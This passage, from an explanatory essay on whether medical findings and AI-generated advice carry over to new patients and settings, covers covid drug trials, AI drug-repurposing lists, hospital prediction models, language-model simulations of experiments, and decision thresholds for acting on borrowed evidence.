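The RECOVERY group says the gap might be due to chance, though one this large would arise only about once in 800 times if the true effects were equal. It also suggests that the earlier trials had enrolled patients who were more likely to benefit, and that other treatments had changed. If two drugs calm the same immune reaction, the second has less of it left to suppress. In RECOVERY, 95% of patients were taking a steroid and 23% tocilizumab, while ACTT-2 did not allow dexamethasone as a covid treatment.

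Steroids can't fully explain why COV-BARRIER's estimate was much larger than RECOVERY's, since about 79% of COV-BARRIER's patients took them. The effect in RECOVERY also didn't clearly differ between patients who were taking steroids or tocilizumab and those who weren't, although fewer than 400 patients were not on a steroid.

Exaggeration in the early results probably contributed. In COV-BARRIER, which supplied half of the information in the eight earlier trials, the drug appeared to prevent more than a third of deaths while barely changing how many patients got worse, a combination that is hard to explain. Small trials also attract more attention when their results are striking. Someone who borrows the first published estimate for a new use should expect the effect to shrink, even if the patients stay the same.

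Vaccination is a less settled explanation. In Bari-SolidAct, 13 of 49 vaccinated patients on baricitinib died within 60 days, compared with 7 of 47 on placebo. Among unvaccinated patients, fewer died on baricitinib than on placebo. The vaccinated patients were on average 11 years older and had more illnesses. RECOVERY, a far larger trial in which 42% of patients had been vaccinated, found no such pattern.

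### Lists of drugs and the missing hit rate

Other groups used knowledge graphs to list candidate drugs. *Repurpose Open Data to Discover Therapeutics for COVID-19 using Deep Learning* (2020) built a graph with 15 million links from 24 million publications and identified 41 approved drugs from it. The paper says that it "by no means recommends specific drugs". Smith and colleagues, whose company had a competing method, reviewed the list in 2021. They reported that the steroids on it had shown some benefit and hydroxychloroquine generally had not, and they knew of no randomised trials of the remaining drugs.

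Hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and lupus, was one of the most widely discussed covid treatments of 2020. In the RECOVERY trial, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 patients under usual care (rate ratio 1.09, interval 0.97 to 1.23), according to the review *Current COVID-19 treatments*. The trial's report, *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2020), concludes that the drug did not reduce deaths. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* combined 13 trials with 18,540 patients and found 8% more deaths at 30 days (interval 0% to 16%) and 24% more serious adverse events.

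A long list of drugs will usually include at least one that works, even if the drugs are chosen at random. If 2% of approved drugs helped against a disease (an invented figure), a random list of 41 would have a 56% chance of including at least one of them, and a random list of 150 would have a 95% chance. *Dr-COVID* (Doshi and Chepuri, 2020) proposed 150 drugs, including dexamethasone. Dexamethasone's inclusion is therefore very weak evidence about the method that produced the list.

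Some developers count a drug as a success if it has entered a clinical trial. Doshi and Chepuri note that 46 of their 150 drugs were in trials. *TeX-Graph* (2020) ranked 8,103 drugs, and its top 100 included about a third of those in covid trials. These counts show that the software's selections often matched those of the people who choose drugs for trials. By this measure, hydroxychloroquine would also have counted as a success, though it failed in covid trials. *TeX-Graph* also ranked dexamethasone first, but the paper cites the trial showing that dexamethasone reduces deaths, so the ranking was not a forecast.

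To calculate a hit rate, researchers need to know how many drugs a system proposed before the trials, how many of those were tested, and how many worked. They also need a comparison, such as the hit rate for drugs that doctors chose without AI. Doctors tend to test the proposals they already find plausible, so the rate among tested drugs may not apply to the rest of the list. BenevolentAI's researchers named one drug in advance, and it worked. One success is too few to show whether their method is usually right or was lucky, especially since the case is famous because it succeeded.

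### Adalimumab for one patient

Idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease is a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025) describes a patient who was about to enter hospice care because several treatments had failed. An AI system had ranked 4,000 existing medicines for the disease and put adalimumab first. Adalimumab treats arthritis and Crohn's disease by blocking TNF, an inflammatory protein. The patient received it and had been in remission for almost two years when the case became public.

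Mumau and colleagues had reasons besides the ranking to try the drug. The ASCO Post's *Using AI to Identify Treatment Options for Castleman Disease* reports that they found raised TNF signalling in patients with the most severe disease. Patients' immune cells also produced more TNF than cells from healthy people when activated. These findings are evidence from the target disease about a late stage of the mechanism, and early supporters of vemurafenib in colorectal cancer had no such evidence.

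A single remission can be strong evidence when the patient would almost certainly have died otherwise. This man's earlier treatments had failed, so a long recovery soon after a new drug is hard to dismiss. But the disease comes in flare-ups, which may subside for other reasons, including the delayed effect of an earlier treatment. The case also can't show how many other patients would respond.

Selective reporting further weakens the evidence from the adalimumab case. Suppose that 5% of such patients would recover whatever they took (another invented figure). If doctors gave AI-suggested drugs to 20 of them, the chance of at least one recovery would be 64% even if every drug was useless. A journal would probably publish the recovery but not the deaths. To judge the adalimumab case, a reader needs to know how many patients had received a drug because this system ranked it highly.

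The next step is a small trial, or at least a record of every patient treated. About 5,000 Americans are diagnosed with Castleman disease each year, so a trial would be slow but possible. The researchers planned a trial for 2025, but it was of a different drug, a JAK1/2 blocker like baricitinib. No trial of adalimumab for the disease appears to have reported results.

### Prediction models in new hospitals

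Many medical AI systems estimate a patient's risk rather than propose treatments. Using one at a new hospital always means extrapolating from the patients in its training data. *External validation* means testing such a model on people or sites not used to build it. Three well-known failures involve models older than today's AI systems, but they show how a model can go wrong in a new setting.

Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data from several trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to train models to predict which patients would improve. The models predicted well for other patients in the same trial, but no better than chance for patients in a new trial. Training a model on all but one of the trials did not improve its predictions for the one left out. The trials tested similar drugs for the same disease, so a user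 comparing their descriptions would have seen few warning signs.

The Epic sepsis model warned staff at hundreds of American hospitals that a patient might be developing sepsis. Researchers usually score such models by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops the condition gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic, the software company that built the model, had reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases there, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and, according to the health-news outlet STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it.

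In 2019 the AI company DeepMind reported a model that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It was trained on data from American veterans, 94% of them men. Cao and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the main parts of the model and found that it performed worse for women, both among veterans and at a university hospital. Retraining it with data from the university hospital, where the sexes were balanced, largely removed the gap there. The gap persisted among veterans, so the shortage of women in the original data does not fully explain it.

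### Changes in the patients and changes in the relation

A model can fail in a new place because the patients are different, or because the same kind of patient faces a different risk there. Both could happen to a model that sorts patients into low and high risk of returning to hospital within a month.

| | Home hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients rated high-risk | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
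| Low-risk patients who return | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| High-risk patients who return | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| All patients who return | 16% | 28% | 16% − 4% = 12% | 16% |

Hospital A has sicker patients, but the model's risks are still correct for each group, so only the *patient mix* has shifted. Hospital B has the same mix as the home hospital, but its high-risk patients return half as often, perhaps because nurses visit them after discharge. The *relation* between patients' characteristics and the outcome has shifted there, so the model overstates the risk. Hospital C has both changes, and they cancel out in the overall rate. A manager who compared only the overall rates would see 16% at both Hospital C and the home hospital and conclude that the model fitted.

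A lower AUC does not show which kind of change has occurred. The model's AUC would fall from 0.68 at the home hospital to 0.53 at a hospital where 95% of patients were high-risk, even if the risks in each group stayed correct, because there would be few low-risk patients to tell apart from the rest. Wong and colleagues' AUC of 0.63 therefore shows that the sepsis model separated patients poorly in Michigan, but it does not explain why.

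*Local validation* means running the model on a hospital's own past patients and comparing its predictions with what happened to them. If this were done separately for each risk group, the model would pass at Hospital A, and the test would expose the error at B and C. The test needs enough patients to distinguish a wrong model from chance. If the model predicts that 40% will return and only 20 of 100 do, it is almost certainly wrong. If only 2 of 10 do, the model could still be correct, since a result that low would occur about one time in six. Hospitals also have to repeat local validation, because their treatments or patients can change after the test.

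An *out-of-range warning* is quicker because it needs no outcome data. The software compares a new patient with the training data and warns the user if the patient is unusual, such as a woman of 95 when the oldest person in the data was 80. Because this only checks overlap, it would have given no warning at Hospital B, where every patient looks familiar and only the consequences have changed. It may also miss a group that is rare in the training data, as women were among the veterans. A warning is therefore a good reason for caution, but the lack of one is not evidence that the prediction is right.

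Using a model to guide treatment can also change the relation between its predictions and patients' outcomes. If staff act on a high-risk alert and prevent the event, the next validation counts that patient as a false alarm, even though the model worked. Hospitals can reduce this problem by recording a model's predictions for a few months without showing them to staff.

### Language models as forecasters of experiments

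Language models can also forecast how people would respond to something nobody has tried on them. Researchers describe a person and an experiment to the model and ask it to answer as that person would. They repeat this with descriptions of many people to simulate the whole experiment, which is much cheaper than running a real one.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations by GPT-4o with foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had run on people. One experiment tested whether people chose riskier responses to an epidemic when the options were described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. Another tested whether people thought a military incident was deliberate, and a third tested whether they rejected a proposal because it came from an adversary.

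GPT-4o reproduced average effects fairly well. When people answered alone, its results matched the human ones in all three experiments, with an effect in the first two and no clear effect in the third. When people discussed the question in groups, the simulated effect was in the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues then examined whether characteristics such as age or political views change the effect. A person borrowing advice faces the same question about these effect modifiers. The simulated and human results agreed in 91 of 108 combinations of experiment and characteristic (84%), but in all 91, neither showed a significant difference. The human data showed a difference in six combinations, and the simulation missed all six. The simulation also produced eleven differences that the human data did not show.

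Someone who predicted "no difference" every time, without using a model, would have been right in 102 of the 108 cases (94%). But this comparison can't prove that the model is unable to find effect modifiers. With 108 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results, so the six differences found in the human data may not be real. A fair test would need experiments in which researchers had firmly established that some people respond differently. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Zhu and colleagues tested 14 others only on average effects.

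The matches on average effects may also not have been forecasts, because the human experiments appeared in 2022 and GPT-4o's training data may have included the results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists memorisation among the main threats to this kind of research.

A much larger comparison covered 156 published experiments. The language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations. If half of all treatments have an effect, a model with both of these rates would be right about 49% of the time when it forecast that a treatment works, no better than a coin toss. This is a bad case rather than a typical one, because the two rates are the highest across models and may not belong to the same model. It still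 shows that a count of correctly predicted successes means little without a count of false alarms. The simulations also tended to exaggerate the size of effects.

Researchers often justify these simulations by showing that a model matches people in some experiments, and then trust it in others where no human data exist. Hullman and colleagues object to this practice, which is itself an extrapolation and runs into the extrapolator's circle. They still consider simulations useful for deciding which experiments to run on people.

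Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a small human sample, which they use to correct the model's bias. In Zhu and colleagues' study, this barely reduced the error. With a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.085 with the model's answers and 0.086 without them. They also tested human samples that over-represented some groups, such as people of a certain age, because predicting the missing people's answers would be most useful there. Adding the model's answers brought the estimate closer to the truth in 41% of 120,000 simulated samples and increased the average error overall.

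## Estimating the odds of transfer and deciding whether to act

Researchers have tested too few AI extrapolations to know how often such extrapolations are right. Someone deciding whether to act on advice from a similar domain can instead start with how often effects have carried over in other cases and adjust that rate for what the earlier checks found. They can then compare the result with the probability that would justify acting.

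### How often effects differ between groups of people

Researchers who compare a treatment's effect in two groups of people seldom find a clear difference. *Sex based subgroup differences in randomized controlled trials* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2016) collected 109 comparisons between men and women from Cochrane reviews. The effect differed significantly in eight, and chance alone would produce five or six. In four cases the first published trial had found a difference, and no later trial confirmed it. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* (Liu, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2019) did the same for age groups. *Comparative effect sizes in randomised trials* (Panagiotou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis, 2013) compared trials in richer countries with those in poorer ones, leaving out eastern Europe.

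| Groups compared | Comparisons | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 109 | 8 (7%) |
| Age groups | 97 | 7 (7%) |
| Adults and children | 128 | 9 (7%) |
| Richer and poorer countries, deaths | 139 | 11 (8%) |
| Richer and poorer countries, main outcome | 127 | 20 (16%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in deaths between countries, because in all 11 cases, including steroids before preterm birth, the treatment looked better in the poorer countries. On average, a risk ratio of 0.80 in poorer countries corresponded to about 0.90 in richer ones. Panagiotou and colleagues suggest that trials with disappointing results may go unpublished more often in poorer countries, or that patients and care really differ. Only five of the 11 differences remained significant when the analysis allowed effects to vary from trial to trial.

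### Why failing to find a difference is weak evidence

Most trials are only just large enough to show whether a treatment works at all. Comparing its effect between two groups of patients takes many more people, so these figures do not mean that more than 90% of effects carry over.

Suppose a treatment saves 4 lives per 100 people on average, and a trial with equal numbers of men and women has an 80% chance of detecting that. If the treatment saves 6 lives per 100 men and 2 per 100 women, the difference between the sexes is as large as the average effect. But its standard error is twice as large, because each sex supplies half the data and both results contain chance error. The trial therefore has only a 29% chance of detecting the difference. If the treatment saves 5 lives per 100 men and 3 per 100 women, the chance is 11%.

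The 7% for men and women is therefore hard to interpret. If every comparison had this much power, 7% could mean that about 10% of treatments have the larger kind of difference, or that about 40% have the smaller kind. Even doubling a trial's size is unlikely to give it enough power to detect meaningful differences between the sexes, according to *Innovative design and modelling to improve sex and gender analysis*.

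The comparisons between adults and children were just as imprecise. Effects were similar on average, but 127 of the 128 comparisons could not rule out a relative difference of more than 20%.

People make the same mistake about whether a treatment works at all. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) describes an early Chinese trial of the antiviral pair lopinavir–ritonavir in 199 patients with severe covid-19. Of those given the drugs, 19.2% died, compared with 25.0% of the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 more, yet the investigators concluded that there was "no benefit". Their trial had not shown that, although the much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths.

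The opposite mistake is to see a difference where there is none. *Evaluation of reported claims of sex-based differences in treatment effects across meta-analyses* examined 115 claims that a treatment worked differently in men and women. Only 27 had statistical support. In 29 cases, the reviewers had found a significant effect in one sex but not the other and treated that as a difference. An effect can be significant only in men because the trial enrolled more of them. An AI answer that a drug "works in men but not in women" therefore needs to be backed by a direct comparison of the two effects.

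### Animals and development programmes

Extrapolations from animals succeed much less often. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) used 122 reviews to follow 367 treatments tested in animals. Among the 281 with more than ten years of follow-up, 50% had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. The approval rate was 1% for circulatory diseases and 20% for cancer, though only 15 of the treatments were for cancer.

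Approval is a stricter test than whether a treatment works in people, because a useful treatment may never be approved if nobody pays for the trials. But the 5% may also be too high. The reviews were about moving treatments from animals to people, and researchers may write such reviews more often in fields that have had some success.

Ineichen and colleagues also report "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and people. The figure is a ratio of two success rates, but an AI summary could easily misreport it as the share of treatments working in animals that also work in people. If 80% of animal studies and 69% of human studies were positive, the ratio would be 0.86 whether or not the same treatments worked in both.

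The estimated odds of transfer can vary tenfold depending on how success is defined. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) followed 83 drugs that had been promising enough in rodents with acute injuries to reach trials in people. Three (4%) were new kinds of drug that regulators approved for the injury tested. The share rises to 8% if we add four approvals with complications, such as drugs that predate modern trial requirements, and to 43% if we also add 29 drugs approved for some other use.

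The effects of social programmes vary a great deal from place to place. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) found that programmes in poorer countries had smaller effects when governments ran them than when academics or charities did. Collins's *Generalisability* reports that Vivalt reviewed 635 papers on 20 types of programme. One study's result correctly predicted the direction of another's 61% of the time, and the predicted size was typically off by about 249%. If a programme raised school attendance by 2 percentage points, a typical prediction would be off by about 5 points.

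A rate of 61% is not much better than a coin toss, but some of the disagreement is probably due to chance error in the studies. If a programme has the same effect in two places, and each study's standard error is as large as that effect, the two results will have the same sign only 73% of the time. If the effect is half the standard error, they will agree 57% of the time.

Effects can also shrink because the first estimate was too high. Collins describes DellaVigna and Linos's study of "nudges", which are small changes in how people are offered a choice. Nudges reported in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American organisations that design nudges. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap.

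### Choosing what to compare a case with

The percentages above cannot be ranked on one scale because they measure different kinds of result: a significant difference, a drug approval and a matching direction. They also come from cases that were not chosen at random.

Wallach and colleagues inspected 1,141 reviews and found only 41 with results for each sex. Liu and colleagues list 162 reviews without an age comparison, and all 97 comparisons they analysed came from 25 reviews. The 7% is too high if researchers are more likely to publish a comparison when they find a difference. But researchers may mostly test a treatment in both groups when they expect it to work in both, in which case the 7% is too low for a case where there is reason for doubt.

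How researchers recruit people matters too. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) notes that some trials enrol people who are likely to respond well, or who have an especially poor outlook, because this makes an effect easier to detect. The effects found in such trials will usually be smaller in ordinary patients.

The starting figure also depends on which past cases seem similar. Before vemurafenib's trials in colorectal cancer, a forecaster could have accurately described it either as a proven drug moving to new patients with the same mutation, which suggests good odds, or as a drug that had worked on colorectal cancer only in the laboratory, which suggests poor odds. It is best to write down two or three comparison classes before looking up their figures, and to use the full range of those figures. Otherwise it is easy to choose the class that supports the answer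 one already wanted.

### Adjusting the starting figure

Before estimating the probability of transfer, a person has to define transfer as a claim that could turn out true or false. An example is "The drug prevents at least 2 heart attacks per 100 people over five years," since "The drug works" is too vague.

For a treatment that has worked in good trials and is moving between ordinary groups of patients, a starting probability of 60% to 90% seems reasonable. This is a judgement based on the rough calculation above, in which 10% to 40% of treatments had a sizeable difference between the sexes. For a treatment tested only in animals, the starting probability should be between 1% and 20%, depending on the disease. For a social programme, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

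The next step is to adjust for what the checks found. This is easiest with odds:

new odds = starting odds × (how often the finding occurs when transfer succeeds ÷ how often it occurs when transfer fails)

Before the 4D and AURORA trials, a starting estimate of 60% to 90% that the benefit of statins would transfer to dialysis patients would have meant odds between 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) and 9 (90 ÷ 10). The main warning sign was that coronary disease causes a small share of deaths on dialysis. If a doctor guessed that a warning like this is two to five times as common before failed transfers as before successful ones, the odds would fall to between 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3 and 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5, or probabilities of 23% to 82%.

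The doctor should report this as "somewhere between about 20% and 80%". The midpoint of 50% would be a guess, because no data exist on how often such warnings come before failures. The range is still useful because it is clearly lower than the starting range, and some decisions do not need a narrower one.

Each fact should count only once. For example, the small share of coronary deaths can appear as a population mismatch, a difference in mechanism and a selection node in a diagram, but it is still one reason for doubt. A failed check should usually lower the estimate more than a passed check raises it.

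A close match is some reason to trust borrowed advice. Yang and colleagues describe RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used American insurance records to imitate 32 trials. Its results correlated with the trials' results at 0.93 where the records allowed a close imitation and at 0.53 where they did not. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and such a project tests for confounding as well as for differences between patients, so it is only a rough guide to borrowed advice.

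### The probability that justifies acting

Suppose a borrowed treatment would save 4 lives per 100 people if the advice transfers, and cost 2 lives per 100 if it fails. With p as the probability of transfer, treating people is better than doing nothing when p × 4 is greater than (1 − p) × 2. This gives a threshold:

threshold = loss if it fails ÷ (loss if it fails + gain if it transfers) = 2 ÷ (2 + 4) = one third

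Acting can therefore be right even when the advice will probably fail. The threshold changes with the stakes, as these invented figures show:

| Lives saved per 100 if it transfers | Lives lost per 100 if it fails | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 80% |

With a range of 20% to 80%, acting is clearly justified in the first row and clearly not in the last. In the two middle rows, the threshold falls within the range, so narrowing the range could change the decision.

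A good decision can still turn out badly. If taking a statin that doesn't work has little downside for a dialysis patient, prescribing one before the trials was reasonable, even though the trials later found little or no benefit.

The gains and losses have to include everything that matters to the person. Manski points out that trials of warfarin for an irregular heartbeat usually treated stroke as the main outcome and major bleeding as a secondary one, although a patient has to weigh them together. Someone who has seen a relative disabled by a stroke may set the threshold differently from someone who has already had a serious bleed.

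Thresholds also apply when the borrowed advice is a risk prediction. Manski gives a formula for choosing between preventive treatment and monitoring. Suppose a patient values staying healthy without treatment at 1, staying healthy with the treatment's side effects at 0.9, and falling ill at 0. If the treatment always prevents the illness, it is the better choice when the risk of illness exceeds (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0), or 10%.

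An error in the prediction matters only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. Suppose a model from another hospital predicts a 40% risk and the true risk is 20%. At a threshold of 10%, the patient is treated either way. At a threshold of 30%, the error leads to a treatment the patient would be better off without. Manski objects to judging models by the area under the curve because it does not show whether a model leads to the right choice.

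### Trying, monitoring, waiting and studying

There are usually other options besides acting fully and doing nothing. When a treatment's effect shows quickly and its harms are reversible, a patient can try it and stop if it fails. For high blood pressure, Manski notes, doctors often prescribe one drug after another until they find one that suits the patient. If stopping early reduced the loss in the first example from 2 lives per 100 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 33% to 11%.

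A trial of treatment is useful only if failure can be seen in time. A person who takes a statin for a year without having a heart attack learns almost nothing about whether it works, because most people would not have had one anyway. Monitoring the wrong thing can be dangerous. Doctors who gave flecainide after heart attacks could see extra heartbeats disappear while the drug raised the risk of death. A trial is also impossible for a decision that happens once, such as whether to give a steroid injection before birth.

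Waiting makes sense when the condition is stable and better evidence is coming. A health service that treats many people may do even better by running a new study. Suppose 1,000 people will need the treatment in the first example in each of the next five years, and a one-year study would settle whether it works.

If the probability of transfer is 40%, treating everyone from the start saves an expected 0.4 lives per 100 people, or 20 lives over five years. If the service instead waits a year for the study and then uses the treatment only if it works, it has a 40% chance of saving 160 lives, which is an expected 64. At a probability of 90%, treating everyone from the start saves an expected 170 lives and waiting saves 144. The two plans are equal at about 71%. Between one third and 71%, treating everyone from the start is better than never using the treatment but worse than waiting for the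 study, though a patient who needs treatment this week can't wait.

The study may not need to be as large as usual. Manski describes a trial that compared removing lymph nodes with monitoring them in 1,939 people with melanoma. Its investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which is an expected loss of 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 points. He and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the expected loss from a wrong choice that low. A trial of that size would be worse at detecting rare harms or differences between patients, so it would provide less evidence for anyone who later wants to apply its result elsewhere.

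### Manski's bounds and GRADE's best available evidence

Manski calls it "wishful extrapolation" to assume, without good reason, that a trial's result holds for ordinary patients. Trials often exclude people with other illnesses, and their participants are volunteers. In a blinded trial, neither doctor nor patient knows which drug the patient is taking, so they can't adjust the treatment as they would in practice.

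He recommends making only credible assumptions and accepting that they may give a range instead of a single figure. Researchers can combine these ranges by keeping only the values that fit all of them. In his example, three studies imply that survival in the target lies between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. Together they imply 50% to 60%. If a fourth study implied 70% to 90%, no value would fit all four, so at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong.

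A person can decide whether to use a treatment based on the range of its possible effects, without giving a probability to each value. Suppose we know only that a borrowed treatment's effect in the target is between 2 lives lost and 4 lives saved per 100.

- The *maximin* rule chooses the option with the least bad worst case. Treating could cost 2 lives and not treating changes nothing, so this rule rejects the treatment.
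- The *minimax regret* rule looks at how much each option could lose compared with the best choice. Treating could turn out 2 lives worse than not treating, and not treating could turn out 4 lives worse than treating, so this rule accepts the treatment.

Maximin is too cautious for most borrowed advice, because it rejects any treatment that might do more harm than good whenever doing nothing is the safe baseline. Minimax regret is more balanced, but it depends entirely on the two ends of the range. With a range from 5 lives lost to 4 saved, it rejects the treatment. If looser assumptions widen the range to 6 lost to 8 saved, it accepts the treatment, even though there is no new evidence in the treatment's favour.

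Guyatt and colleagues prefer weak indirect evidence to none. Manski would also keep such evidence, but he would express it differently. A GRADE rater keeps the borrowed estimate and lowers its certainty, so the summary might read "saves 4 lives per 100, low certainty". Manski would replace the estimate with a range, such as "2 lives lost to 4 saved per 100".

The GRADE version is easier to produce and is enough when the treatment is cheap and safe, because the threshold for acting is then low. The range is more useful when a failure could kill, because it shows whether harm is possible and how much. But someone has to choose the assumptions behind the range, and a range that reflects the real uncertainty may be too wide to support a decision. They then have to estimate a probability or gather more evidence.

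Yang and colleagues offer a stricter rule for analysts who adjust a trial's result for a new population. The adjusted result can support a decision only if the analysts specified their key assumption and a test of it in advance. If a randomised trial in the target population is feasible and ethical, it should provide the main evidence.

### A procedure for an AI answer

1. **State the claim in full.** Write down who received what, compared with what, and how much it changed which outcome over what period.
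2. **Open the study.** Check that it contains the claim, and whom the researchers enrolled and excluded. Search for trials in the target group, because a good one outweighs everything below.
3. **List the mismatches.** Compare population, intervention, comparator and outcome, and mark the differences that could substantially change the effect.
4. **Check the mechanism.** Find the latest stage at which the target might differ, and ask for evidence from the target about that stage.
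5. **Check the setting.** Compare staff, equipment, diagnosis and follow-up care with what the study had.
6. **Recalculate if data exist.** Adjust for known differences, check overlap, and work out how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the conclusion.
7. **Estimate the probability of transfer.** Define success, take a starting range from two or three comparison classes, and adjust it once for each separate finding.
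8. **Find the threshold.** Estimate the gain if the advice transfers and the loss if it fails, using what matters to the person affected.
9. **Decide.** Act if the whole range is above the threshold. If the range includes the threshold, look for the fact most likely to narrow it, or consider a reversible trial of treatment, waiting or a new study.
10. **Plan for failure.** Before starting, agree what to monitor and what result would be a reason to stop.

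Refuse to act on the answer if any of these is true:

- Nobody can find the study, or the study does not support the claim.
- A good trial in the target group has found harm or no worthwhile benefit.
- The setting lacks something the treatment needs to be safe.
- The whole range is below the threshold.
- The range includes the threshold, a failure would be serious and irreversible, and waiting is safe.

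A refusal means only that the answer is not a good enough reason to act. The treatment may still work, and a specialist may know of better evidence.
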